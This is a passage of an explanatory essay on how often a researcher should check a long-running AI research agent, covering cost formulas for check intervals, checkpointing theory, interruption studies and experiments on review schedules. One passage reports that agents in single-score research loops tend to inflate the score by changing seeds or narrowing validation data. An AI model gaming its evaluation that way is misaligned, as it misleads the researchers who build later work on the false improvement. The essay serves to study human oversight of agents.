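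Careless review makes the cost look smaller. Suppose she accepts every correct run but also one in five bad ones. She then stops after 1.8 attempts on average instead of 2.2 and spends about $1,180. But about a fifth of the results she accepts are wrong, and her later experiments rest on them. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives exact formulas for this trade-off between accepted errors and the cost of retries when an imperfect verifier checks an agent's work.

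### When a failed attempt is not waste

Karpathy's autoresearch discarded 680 of its 700 experiments over two days, but the run was still worthwhile. Each model is scored by its error on text it has not trained on, measured per byte so that models that tokenize text differently can be compared. The agent may edit only the file that trains the model, so it can undo a failed change by restoring that file.

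Each rejected change uses five minutes of training, and nothing later depends on it. It doesn't count as an error under the definition used here, because no work has to be redone. Two days of running produced 20 improvements, or one every 2.4 hours, which comes to $96 each at $40 an hour.

Failed runs can still be useful. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, built on Karpathy's loop to study how a simulated four-legged robot learns to avoid obstacles. Before each experiment, their agents write down a prediction and what would count against it, and they cannot edit this afterwards. About three quarters of the predictions were wrong, which told the group which explanations to stop pursuing.

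This kind of loop uses a lot of GPU time when each change takes a long time to score. In the data job, testing one filter takes thirteen hours of training and evaluation. If one filter in 35 helped, as with the changes Karpathy's agent made, finding a good one would take 455 hours, or almost nineteen days on one GPU. Zhang and colleagues save compute by training with one random seed first and adding two more only if the result looks promising. In the data job, that would mean training one pair of models before the other two, so a clearly bad filter would use four hours of training instead of twelve. A shorter test also saves compute, but a change that helps in five minutes of training may not help in a long run. The blogger adlrocha points out in *Auto-research* that the agent in autoresearch also tunes the model to the particular GPU it is using.

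Noise does more damage because it lets bad changes through. Suppose an agent tries 700 changes that do nothing, and the loop gives each one a single noisy score. The first change beats the original score half the time, the second beats both earlier scores a third of the time, and so on. These chances add up to about six new records, all of which the loop would wrongly report as improvements. Each lucky record also raises the score that a real improvement has to beat. Running more seeds reduces the problem but multiplies the compute needed for each test. Even a careful audit can't always separate noise from mistakes. In 76 of the RECLAIM runs, the agent followed the paper's method but didn't reproduce its result, and Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell whether the agent or random variation was to blame.

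A score that the agent can game offers no such protection. Zhang and colleagues warn that loops with a single score tend to raise it by changing seeds or narrowing the validation data. The loop keeps such a change and compares every later proposal with the inflated score. Real improvements then look like failures, and the agent builds its next experiments on a change that improved nothing. Karpathy's rules forbid the agent to change the evaluation code. Zhang and colleagues also keep the evaluation fixed, and a second agent reviews each experiment's code before launch, so rejecting a change uses no GPU time.

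## What does each check cost the researcher?

The $20 for a check in the sixteen-hour job pays for ten minutes of the researcher's time. Whether that is enough depends on how long the agent has been running, because some parts of a check always take about the same time, while others take longer when she has more of its work to catch up on.

### The parts of a check

Suppose she checks the data job when the filter is ready, two and a half hours in. She has to notice that the agent is waiting and put down whatever else she is doing. She recalls what she asked for and what the agent has done since, then reads the code, the log and some of the documents the filter would remove. She decides whether the agent should go on, writes a correction and finds her place in her other work. These are illustrative times for that check and for a single review after all sixteen hours:

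| Part of the check | After 2.5 hours | After 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that it is due | 0.5 min | 0.5 min |
| Leaving other work | 0.5 min | 0.5 min |
| Rebuilding the context of the run | 1 min | 6 min |
| Reading the trace or results | 4 min | 26 min |
| Deciding | 1 min | 1 min |
| Writing the correction | 1 min | 1 min |
| Returning to other work | 2 min | 2 min |
| Total | 10 min | 37 min |

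The fixed parts of each check take five minutes. Rebuilding the context and reading take about two minutes for every hour the agent has run, or 32 minutes over the whole job, however often she checks. Checking every four hours would take 52 minutes in all, and checking every half hour would take more than three hours. Checking every five minutes would take longer than the job itself and leave her no time for other work.

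In practice, the time a check takes doesn't grow this evenly. The amount she has to read depends on how many decisions the agent has made, and a two-hour training run adds only a few lines to the log. Her memory of the run probably fades quickly at first and slowly afterwards, so she may forget little more over a weekend than overnight. Deciding can also take longer after a long run, because she has to work out which results she can keep.

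Noticing takes seconds of her attention, but the delay before it can be long, and in the closely steered version of the job that delay left the GPU idle overnight. Staying alert for the next check also takes effort. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed twelve people who use agents daily, and one reported missing the end of runs "all the time" despite watching for it. The effort grows when several runs overlap. Users of *ParallelPilot* (2026), a tool for coordinating coding agents, rated the mental effort of tracking every agent at 2.75 on average with the tool and 4.63 without it.

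Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich described much the same trade-off for robots in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). An operator instructs a robot and turns to something else, and the robot's performance gradually falls. Neglect time (N) is how long the operator can ignore the robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (I) is how long the operator then needs to restore performance. The robot therefore takes I/(I + N) of the operator's time. By the same formula, a ten-minute check after every two and a half hours of running takes about 6% of a researcher's time, and a six-minute check after every half hour takes about 17%.

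The comparison with robots fails when the agent's error is invisible. An operator can usually see that a robot has stopped at an obstacle, but in the overnight job the researcher could not tell from the logs that the agent's neglect time had run out.

### What interruptions cost

Gloria Mark, who studies how people work with computers at the University of California, Irvine, told Gallup that people who returned to interrupted work on the same day did so after 23 minutes and 15 seconds on average, usually after doing about two other tasks. This figure is often cited as the time people need to refocus after an interruption, but it measures how long they stayed away from the task, not how long they needed to concentrate again once they returned.

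*No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005) reports a similar number. Observers followed 24 managers, analysts and developers at one company for about three days each and timed their activities to the second. People returned to 77% of interrupted work on the same day, after 25 minutes and 26 seconds on average. The standard deviation was almost 55 minutes, more than twice the average, so a few very long gaps probably raised the average above the typical gap.

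The workers found interruptions about their current task helpful and interruptions that moved them to another task disruptive. One said that he forgot what he had been testing and sometimes tested it again. By that account, an agent's question disrupts the researcher less if they are already thinking about the same project.

A later experiment, *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), found no such difference in working time. It had 48 people, mostly German students, answer emails as a personnel manager. In two of the three rounds, a supervisor phoned or messaged them about every two minutes with questions about personnel or unrelated matters such as the company party. Not counting the time spent on the questions, people took 22.8 minutes to answer the emails without interruptions, 20.3 minutes with related questions and 20.6 with unrelated ones. The number of errors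 did not differ significantly. People wrote shorter emails when they were interrupted, and they rated their stress at more than 9 on a 20-point scale, compared with 6.9 without interruptions. Writers sometimes cite this experiment for the 23-minute figure, which does not appear in it.

An email holds little context to lose, so the experiment is weaker evidence about someone in the middle of debugging. For developers, *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10–15 minutes for bug fixes and 30–60 minutes for architecture and security tasks. If the researcher lost fifteen minutes instead of two each time she returned to her other work, checking the data job every half hour would take about ten hours of her time. The same paper cites a study of 17 developers in which interrupting oneself could be more disruptive than an interruption from outside, and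 a researcher who breaks off to check on the agent interrupts herself. She can avoid much of this disruption by checking when she has just finished something else.

### What reading the run costs

For a long run, reading is the largest part of the check. Most of the people Pu and colleagues interviewed found the agent's trace, the record of its reasoning and actions, illegible. In the multi-step tasks of *When Should Users Check?* (2025), diagnosing mistakes took only a small part of the total time, but users had far less to search than a researcher does after an overnight run.

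A better display can shorten the search. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) built an interface that separates an agent's reasoning from its commands, shows how it spent its time and previews the files it produced. They tested it on the records of four runs, in which an agent either trained an image classifier or improved a prompt for answering medical questions. Eight participants each answered 14 or 15 questions about one run in AgentGUI and about another in the standard dashboard for the same agent.

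AgentGUI cut the average time per question from 145 to 90 seconds, or 38% (p = 0.023). If the display made no difference, each person's difference would be equally likely to favour either interface. Across eight people that gives 256 equally likely patterns, and the p-value is the share of them, about six, that produce an average difference as large as the one observed. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93%, partly because one participant scored 50% on the standard dashboard.

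At these speeds, answering all the questions about one run takes about 22 minutes instead of 35. But the participants were told which facts to look up and given guidance on where to find them. The researcher with the overnight report didn't know to ask about training length, and the study doesn't show whether a better display would have prompted her.

A display can also point out choices that the instructions left open. Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a side chat that reads the run as it happens and lists decisions the agent made without being asked. Six of the sixteen people who tried it discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One designer didn't find its notes on an algorithm useful, because she had deliberately left that level of detail to the agent. Using Sidecar also took more mental effort, with a median mental demand rating of 5 out of 7, compared with 2.5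 without it.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a second model could do some of the checking. Small agents with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters had to produce 15 files from a synthetic patient chart. If any were missing, a larger model audited the work and sent the agent back with comments. After one audit, the share of runs that completed the task rose from 10% to 26% for the smallest agent, from 54% to 70% and from 44% to 78% for the middle two, and from 92% to 98% for the largest. The audits used less than 1% of the tokens.

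The paper calls this drift prevention, but the scoring program checked only whether the files existed. The overnight data job would have passed, since all its files were there. The experiment also compares each run before and after the audit, so some of the gain may come from a second attempt.

### What constant watching costs

Watching the agent throughout would save the researcher from leaving and returning, but people do this kind of monitoring badly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about people who supervise automatic industrial processes, Lisanne Bainbridge drew on earlier experiments and wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A healthy training log is that kind of display. She also pointed out that operators lose the skills they need to take over, because the machine now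 does the work that kept them in practice.

People also watch a system less closely when it is usually right. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that this complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and persists despite practice. A researcher who monitors an agent while doing other work is in this position, and a more reliable agent gives her even less reason to look.

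Watching without acting also weakens a person's grasp of the situation. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. People who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide after the failure, and those who had kept more control lost track of it less. Endsley and Kiris attributed this loss to the shift from actively working on a problem to passively following it. If the same holds for agents, a researcher who has watched a run all afternoon may still have to work out what the agent has been doing before she can correct it.

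In interviews by Pu and colleagues, ten of the twelve people often watched their agents to catch mistakes, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But they mostly felt that watching wasted their time, and one person without a technical background had given up on following the agent, saying, "I basically trust it." The sample is small and comes from a single company.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests asking the person questions at high-stakes moments, for example what evidence would change their mind. Each question makes the check a little longer but gives the researcher something to decide. In the data job, a question about what the comparison assumed might have led her to notice the training length.

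### Are runs of a few minutes the worst length?

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin and the code editor Windsurf, claims some waits are too long to sit through and too short to use for anything else. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini*, call this range the "Semi-Async Valley of Death" and advise avoiding it "at all costs". Another vendor's post, *Bridging the semi-async valley of death*, defines the range as five seconds to several minutes.

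The claim suits what Cognition sells. Cognition made it in a post announcing a fast model for searching code, and repeated it when presenting a fast model for finding bugs. The firm also sells Windsurf for interactive work and Devin for unattended work. In *Cognition*, swyx, who co-wrote the post, named having both products as a reason for joining the firm and disclosed that most of the equity and investor capital in his own company was moving into it. Silas Alberti, another co-author, appears in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), which promotes Claude Fable 5 as the first model he would trust to run overnight.

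Pan and colleagues roughly estimate, without data, that the chance of losing concentration rises by 10% with every second of waiting, and they call their own five-second target arbitrary. If this means that one in ten of the people still concentrating lose focus each second, 41% have lost it after five seconds and 96% after thirty. A two-minute wait would then break concentration almost as often as a twenty-minute one, so the argument against medium waits has to be based on what people can do with the time.

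If switching to other work and back takes the researcher five minutes, she loses the least time by sitting through shorter waits and switching during longer ones. If an hour of agent work is split into ten-minute waits, she then loses 30 minutes, and if it runs in one piece, she loses five. If it is split into waits of five minutes or less, she loses the whole hour, even if each wait lasts only seconds. Medium waits are therefore worse than long ones, but they are worse than very short ones only if unbroken concentration is very valuable.

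A researcher often can't tell in advance how long a wait will be. One person Pu and colleagues interviewed said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". The researcher can limit the loss by waiting five minutes, then switching to other work if the agent hasn't finished. She then loses at most ten minutes, five waiting and five switching, and never more than twice what she would have lost had she known the length of the wait.

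The closest test of the claim is Pu and colleagues' experiment with Sidecar. Sixteen people spent about fifteen minutes on each of two tasks, building small web tools or generating videos, once with the side chat and once without. The median wait was about 75 seconds. Without the side chat, people left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits and gave a median rating of 6 out of 7 for how fragmented their attention felt. With it, they left in 7 of 63 waits and the median rating fell to 3, although the waits were about as long. So the effect of a minute's wait on a person's attention depends partly on whether they have something related to do.

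The experiment confirms that people dislike waits of this length, but it didn't compare them with much shorter or longer ones, so it can't show that they are the worst. The tasks were assigned and had little at stake, and five participants said novelty played a part in their engagement. Several of the researchers work at Google DeepMind and ran the study on Google's agent products, so they too have an interest in how people experience such waits.

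Most waits in research runs fall outside the disputed range. In the data job, waits of a few minutes come only in the first hour, while the agent reads the code and writes the filter. The researcher can avoid most of them by asking the agent to finish the filter before it reports. Every later step takes at least half an hour. Karpathy's five-minute training runs would be a nuisance to wait through, but nobody has to, because the loop scores each result automatically.

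## How long should an agent work between checks?

The best interval between checks minimizes the total time lost to checking and to spoiled work. A researcher can estimate it by putting rough guesses of three numbers into a short formula.

### The square-root rule

Each check costs c, which covers the researcher's time and anything else the check uses up. An hour of running costs w, which includes tokens, GPU time and the value of having the result sooner. Errors occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the same simplification as in the budget for the whole run. The researcher chooses the check interval, τ.

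If she checks every τ hours, checks add c/τ to the cost of each hour. At $20 a check, checking every two hours adds $10 an hour. Errors add more as the interval grows. A short interval contains an error with probability of about λτ, and if she then sends the agent back to the last check, it repeats τ hours of work at a cost of wτ. That comes to λτ × wτ per interval, or λwτ per hour. The extra cost per hour, on top of w, is therefore

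c/τ + λwτ

The cost of checks falls as the interval grows, and the cost of repeated work rises. Their sum is smallest where its slope is zero, −c/τ² + λw = 0, which gives

τ = √(c/(λw))

For the data job, with c = $20, w = $40 and λ = 0.05, this is √10, or about 3.2 hours. Because of the square root, the interval changes proportionally less than the inputs do. If checks become four times as expensive, she should check half as often, and if errors become four times as common, twice as often.

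At the best interval, she can expect to spend as much on checks as on repeated work, so she can judge her schedule without the formula. If she has spent much more on checks than on repeated work over the past month, she is probably checking too often.

### What different intervals cost in the sixteen-hour job

The simple formula ignores the chance that the repeated work also goes wrong. She needs e^(λτ) attempts on average to complete an interval, and each attempt costs wτ + c, so an interval costs (wτ + c)e^(λτ). The job has 16/τ intervals, so its exact cost is (16/τ)(wτ + c)e^(λτ).

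| Check interval | Number of checks if nothing goes wrong | Cost if nothing goes wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 64 | $1,920 | $1,944 |
| 1 hour | 16 | $960 | $1,009 |
| 2 hours | 8 | $800 | $884 |
| 3.2 hours | 5 | $740 | $868 |
| 4 hours | 4 | $720 | $879 |
| 8 hours | 2 | $680 | $1,014 |
| 16 hours (end review) | 1 | $660 | $1,469 |

Checking every 15 minutes costs more than not checking until the end, but between those extremes the interval matters little. Any interval from two to four hours costs within 2% of the minimum, and checking every hour costs about as much as checking every eight hours. In the simple formula, doubling or halving the best interval raises the extra cost by only a quarter.

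This is fortunate, because she can't know λ precisely. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) notes the same difficulty with computer hardware, where the average time between failures may be hard to estimate for a particular machine.

 

Suppose she has found six errors in her last 120 hours of agent work. That suggests a rate of 0.05 per hour, but with so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.07. The best interval for rates in that range is between 2.7 and 4.1 hours, and 3.2 hours is a good choice throughout. If the true rate were 0.2, four times her estimate, checking every 3.2 hours would cost $1,403, compared with $1,149 for the best interval. Reviewing only at the end would cost more than $16,000, because she would need about 25 attempts.

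Zhao and colleagues, whose *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* gave the formulas for imperfect verifiers, derive the same exact cost formula for an agent that works in steps and solve it for the best interval. For the data job, that interval is 2.9 hours. Sixteen hours doesn't divide evenly by 2.9, but five checks and six checks both cost $868.

They tested the forecast with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of sixteen arithmetic steps, where each step needs the previous answer. The model got about 4.9% of steps wrong. A program checked each stretch of steps perfectly, and they counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. Of the intervals they tried, the formula predicted that 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively, would need the fewest calls in total, and the measurements matched each time. This is good evidence for the rule's arithmetic, but an arithmetic chain with a perfect checker is about as favourable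 a case as one could choose.

Even there, the error rate varied sharply between points in a chain. They show that this matters less than it might, because if the rate always stays between a low and a high value, the expected cost stays between the costs for those two values. With a rate anywhere from 0.02 to 0.1 per hour, checking the data job every 3.2 hours has an expected cost between $789 and $1,019, while reviewing it only at the end has an expected cost between $909 and $3,269.

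### What belongs in the cost of a check

The table uses a cost of $20 for every check, but a check takes a fixed five minutes plus about two minutes of reading and rebuilding context for each hour the agent has run. At $2 a minute, that is $10 per check plus $4 per hour of running.

She has to do the reading however she divides it up, so it belongs with the hourly cost, and only the fixed $10 belongs in c. The best interval becomes √(10/(0.05 × 44)), or about 2.1 hours. Zhao and colleagues note that if the cost of a check were entirely proportional to the work it covers, the best policy would be to check after every step. The more a tool shortens the fixed parts of a check, such as noticing that it is due and returning to other work, the more often she should check.

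If the agent stops until she replies, c also includes the cost of waiting. At $40 an hour, a half-hour wait adds $20, which doubles the cost of the check and lengthens the best interval from 3.2 to 4.5 hours. Stopping from ten in the evening until nine the next morning adds $440. No plausible error rate for this job is high enough to justify that, so the agent should keep working overnight and she should read the work in the morning.

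### Resuming from the first error

The rule so far sends the agent back to the last check whenever it finds an error. If she can resume from just before the first error, it costs her only half an interval of work on average. The extra cost per hour is then c/τ + λwτ/2, which is smallest at

τ = √(2c/(λw))

or about 4.5 hours for the data job. Four checks bring the expected cost to $800, against $932 for end review. Checks therefore save $132 here, compared with about $600 when she has to start again from the last check. Saved copies and a traceable error already do much of the work that checks would otherwise do.

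J. W. Young published this form of the rule in 1974 to decide how often a long computation should save its state in case the computer fails. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) give a short derivation in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*. Failures come T_f hours apart on average, a save takes T_s, and the computation saves every T_c hours. It makes T_f/T_c saves between failures. Each failure destroys half an interval of work on average and takes some time to recover from. The total lost time is smallest when T_c = √(2 T_f T_s). A cluster that fails once an hour should save every 1.4 minutes if a save takes one second and every 7.7 minutes if it takes thirty. Replacing T_f with 1/λ and T_s with c/w gives the researcher's version.

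A crash stops the computation at once and destroys the good work done since the last save. An agent keeps working after an error, so the work before the error is fine and the work after it is wasted. A researcher who can't tell where the error began has to discard the whole interval instead of about half of it, which is why the 2 is missing from the first rule.

J. T. Daly later refined Young's formula to include recovery time. In the overnight story, the researcher needed forty minutes to find the faulty line. Including that time in Daly's formula lengthens the interval by only about four minutes, because she has to recover once per error however often she checks.

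Saving and checking don't have to happen together. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, studied errors that stay hidden until the system runs a verification. When a save took 6 seconds and a verification took 100, the best pattern was three saves for each verification. Saving an agent's work takes even less time, since it only means committing the code and copying the intermediate files. If the data agent saves every half hour, it has 32 copies by the end. Once the researcher knows what the error is, she can test the middle copy, then the middle of the half where the error first appears, and so on, finding the last clean copy in about five tests.

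The person supervising an agent also has to keep old copies of its work, because an agent that overwrites its own files keeps only the latest one. In one of Aupy and colleagues' examples, a system works for ten days and keeps only its last three saves. When faster hardware made it worthwhile to save every 35 minutes instead of every 100, the three saves covered a shorter stretch of time. The risk that an error would spoil all three before anyone detected it rose from about 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 2.

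### Checks that miss errors

Suppose a check catches an existing error with probability q, and a later check has the same chance of catching an error that an earlier one missed. An error then survives for 1/q checks on average and spoils τ/q hours of work. The extra cost per hour becomes c/τ + λwτ/q, and the best interval shrinks to

τ = √(cq/(λw))

If she catches half of the errors, the best interval for the data job is 2.2 hours instead of 3.2. With seven evenly spaced checks, the probability that the report she accepts contains an error is about 11%. It rises to about 38% if she reviews only at the end, because she then has only one chance to catch each error.

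At the best interval, the extra cost per hour is 2√(λwc/q), so it depends on the cost of a check divided by its chance of catching an error (c/q). A $20 check that catches half the errors adds $17.90 an hour. A $40 check that catches 90% adds $18.90, and she needs it only every 4.2 hours. For about a dollar more an hour, the $40 check leaves an error in about 2% of accepted reports instead of 11%, so it is the better choice whenever anyone will build on the result.

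The formula also assumes that checking more often doesn't make her check worse.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review quality can fall when approval requests become too frequent or come under time pressure. If q drops as the interval between checks shrinks, checking more often can be counterproductive.

A second check may also not be an independent chance to catch an error. In the data job, someone who doesn't think to ask about training length at the first check probably won't think of it at the fourth. Repeating the same check doesn't help with such an error, but asking a different question might.

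### Choosing the checks step by step

The square-root rule spaces checks evenly and needs no plan. When the steps of a task are known, a more detailed method can choose which steps to check after. Jieyu Zhou and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed one in *When Should Users Check?*, presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in 2026.

In an initial study, eight people supervised commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When something went wrong, most people checked whether the final state was right, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything from there. In 5 of the 40 trials, people failed to identify an error. In three of these, they could see that the result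 was wrong but didn't find where the error began, partly because they expected the agent to fix its own mistake later.

The model turns this sequence into expected time. Suppose a task has N steps, and the person has confirmed that everything up to step i is correct. If the next check comes after step j, the expected time to a correct finish is

T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(i, m) × (diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m−1))

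The sum runs over every step m from i+1 to j. The terms are:

- confirm(j) is the time to judge whether the state after step j is right.
- P(i, j) is the probability that steps i+1 to j all succeed, which is the product of their separate success probabilities.
- V(j) is the smallest value of T(j, k) over all possible next checks k, so it is the expected time still to come if the person always chooses the best next check.
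- F(i, m) is the probability that step m is the first to go wrong, meaning that the steps before it succeed and it fails.
- The last bracket is the time to inspect the steps one by one up to m, explain the mistake, wait while the agent redoes steps m to j, and carry on from step m−1, the last correct one.

The time already spent on the agent's first attempt is the same under every schedule, so the formula leaves it out.

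Each T depends on the values of V for later steps, so the calculation works backwards from the end, where there is always a check. For each step, it compares every possible next check and records the one with the lowest T. This method, called dynamic programming, avoids testing every combination of checks separately.

The paper's example has five steps with success probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Each confirmation, diagnosis and redo takes one unit of time per step. The calculation leaves out the time to explain a correction, because every error needs one under any schedule. Once step 4 is confirmed, the only choice is to check after step 5, so the expected remaining time is T(4, 5) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + T(4, 5)), or 1.53 units. Once step 3 is confirmed, the expected remaining time is 2.96 units with a check after step 4 and 2.39 units without one. The person should therefore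 skip the check after step 4.

In the paper's schedule, once step 1 is confirmed, the remaining checks come after steps 2, 3 and 5. With the same numbers, the formula gives a different answer for the earlier steps. From a confirmed step 2, checking after step 3 leads to 3.67 units, while going straight to the end leads to 3.22, because the extra check adds 0.9 units on average and saves only 0.45. Worked back to the start, the formula gives one check after step 2 and one at the end. The method is sound either way, but anyone using it should recompute the example before relying on the schedule.

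Zhou and colleagues also simulated schedules that place checks at random, with 5,000 runs for each. Jobs took longer with very few or very many checks, as in the table for the data job. Their own schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which had the same number of checks on average. When every step is equally risky, as in these simulations, the number of checks matters more than their exact positions.

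### What happened when people used the schedule

In the main experiment, 48 people from a university community supervised simulated agents. The software fixed in advance how long each step took and which step went wrong, using mistakes that real agents had made, such as failing to replace an item that was out of stock. There were three kinds of task:

| Task | Steps | Assumed success per step | Time saved by the schedule |
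|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| Overcooked, a cooking game | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |

Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's schedule and once with a check only at the end. The error came at the same place both times. A seventh trial contained no error, so that people wouldn't always expect one.

Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the schedule, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds with end review. People spent more total time confirming, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they only had to consider the latest steps. Diagnosis took 17% less time and redoing took 22% less. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the intermediate checks and 7 preferred a single check at the end. Most disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

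The time saved depended on where the error occurred. The schedule cut total time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle of the task. When the error came late, the schedule was 4.5% slower, because the earlier checks had found nothing. Whether a researcher should therefore put more of her checks near the start is a separate question from how many she needs.

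Every trial in this comparison contained an error. At the model's assumed success rates, about a third of such tasks would finish without an error. Intermediate checks only add time to those tasks, so the average saving over all tasks would be smaller than 13.54%.

The participants also had nothing else to do while the agent worked, and execution made up 78% of the time they spent. A researcher with a sixteen-hour run does something else while it runs. An hour of redone work costs her money and delays her results but takes little of her attention, whereas every check takes some. This favours fewer checks than a model that counts all time equally would suggest. The square-root rule accounts for this by weighting running time and checks separately.

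### Where research breaks the models

Zhou and colleagues state that their model assumes results are either correct or incorrect, the person doesn't know the task well and has to review it from the beginning, errors carry forward into later steps, and once someone has confirmed a step, everything before it is correct. The square-root rule makes a similar assumption about confirmed work. These assumptions fit simple tasks, such as a shopping list, better than research projects.

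Even in everyday tasks, people couldn't always say what counted as an error. One agent booked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and participants struggled to judge whether it had made a mistake. Research involves many such choices. If the data agent treats two documents as duplicates when 80% of their text matches, one researcher might accept that and another might redo the filter at 90%. They would count different numbers of errors in the same run, so they would get different values of λ and should check at different intervals.

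Confirmed work can also turn out to be wrong. The researcher may look at fifty of the documents that a filter would remove, approve the filter, and learn from the evaluation twelve hours later that it also removed most of the computer code. In the models, she never has to go back past her last check, but in practice she often discovers an earlier mistake through a later result.

Some errors are much harder to fix than others. A wrong label in the final analysis takes minutes to fix, the wrong training length wastes thirteen and a half hours, and deleting the only copy of a data set can't be undone. A single value of w averages over the first two and can't represent the third. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues for focusing attention just before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, since a check after a payment or a sent message comes too late. A researcher can keep the square-root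 interval for ordinary work and add a compulsory check before any such change, however reliable the agent is. Zhou and colleagues suggest such checks as future work.

Both models also count only the errors that a check prevents, but checks can help a researcher decide what she wants by showing her early results. Including this benefit would favour shorter intervals, though nobody has a good estimate of its size.

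The step-by-step method is also hard to apply because it needs a list of the steps and a success probability for each, while a research agent often chooses its next experiment only after seeing the last result. Zhou and colleagues deal with changing plans by recomputing the schedule for the remaining steps. They also suggest updating each probability from experience. For example, if benchmark results count as nine successes and one failure, the estimate starts at 90%, and two failures in the researcher's own project lower it to 9 out of 12, or 75%.

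The right interval also depends on how the current run is going. *Cadence* (2026) reports a test in which a second model gave a coding agent guidance every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. On tasks the agent had failed without help, it solved 24% with guidance every 3 steps and 14% with guidance every 15. On tasks it had already solved alone, the trend reversed. The researcher doesn't know in advance which kind of run she has, but she can choose the time of the next check after each one. She can shorten the interval if she has just found an error, or lengthen it if the agent's work was better than she expected.

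## At which points in a run is a check worth most?

The square-root rule spaces checks evenly because it treats every hour of a run as equally risky. In the data job, the agent makes nearly all its choices in the first two and a half hours and the last hour and a half. For the twelve hours in between, it only trains models. A ten-minute check by the researcher can save more than thirteen hours of work or none, depending on when it happens.

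### Why early checks might be worth more

Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, ask where a person should place a fixed number of reviews in a long job. An agent builds something in T stages, such as the paragraphs of a text. The person knows what the finished work should be like, but writing all of it down would take too long, so the agent starts from an incomplete description. The person reviews the work K times. After each review the agent revises what it has made and carries on with a better idea of the goal. The best schedule minimizes

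J = E[Σ (w_t − Z_t)²] + Σ c(s_k)

Here Z_t is what the person wants from stage t, and w_t is what the finished work contains for that stage. The kth review comes after stage s_k and costs c(s_k). The first sum measures how far the result misses the person's intent, averaged over what that intent might be, and the second is the cost of reviewing. The theory rests on five assumptions:

- What the person wants from a later stage doesn't depend on the drafts the agent has produced since the last review.
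- The expected error of a draft depends only on how many stages have passed since the last review.
- That error grows with every stage.
- A review cuts the error of the stages since the previous review to a fixed fraction, κ.
- A later review costs more, because there is more draft to read.

Suppose a stage's error is one unit for each stage since the last review. A gap of four stages then has a total error of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units. Two gaps of four add up to 20 units, while a gap of three and a gap of five add up to 21. So if reviews took no time or effort, the best gaps would be as equal as possible.

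This changes when the draft keeps growing, because each review then takes longer. If the person plans three reviews and lets the agent work one stage longer before the first, all three reviews have to cover one more stage of text. An extra stage just before the third review lengthens only that review. Luo and Ding prove that the best gaps between reviews therefore never shrink as the work proceeds, and they call this the nonuniformity principle.

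In the simplest version, error grows steadily and the effort of a review is proportional to the length of the draft. Each gap between reviews should then be about r/κ stages longer than the one before, where r is the effort of reading one stage divided by the error that one more unreviewed stage adds. With κ = 0.2 and r = 0.4, each gap is two stages longer than the last, so a ten-stage job is reviewed after stages 1, 4 and 9. If reading effort rises steeply enough, the best schedule puts all the reviews in the first K stages and leaves the rest unreviewed.

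### What the experiments found

Luo and Ding tried six schedules on two kinds of job, each with ten stages. In the first, an agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from only each paper's title and abstract. In the second, it built ten web pages, one section at a time. A language model stood in for the human reviewer and was given the target, which was either the published section or a document describing the intended design. The same model then scored the finished work from 1 to 10.

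The effort of reviewing a text was measured by the number of tokens the reviewer had to read. For the web pages, it was the sum of the stage numbers at which the reviews took place.

| Reviews after stages | Related work: quality | Related work: tokens read | Web pages: quality | Web pages: review cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 | 10 |
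| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 | 24 |

For the related-work sections, three reviews raised quality by about a point, whenever they took place. The five schedules differed by at most 0.2, little more than their standard errors of 0.12 to 0.18. Late reviews gave equally good text but took 60% more reading than reviews at 1, 4 and 9.

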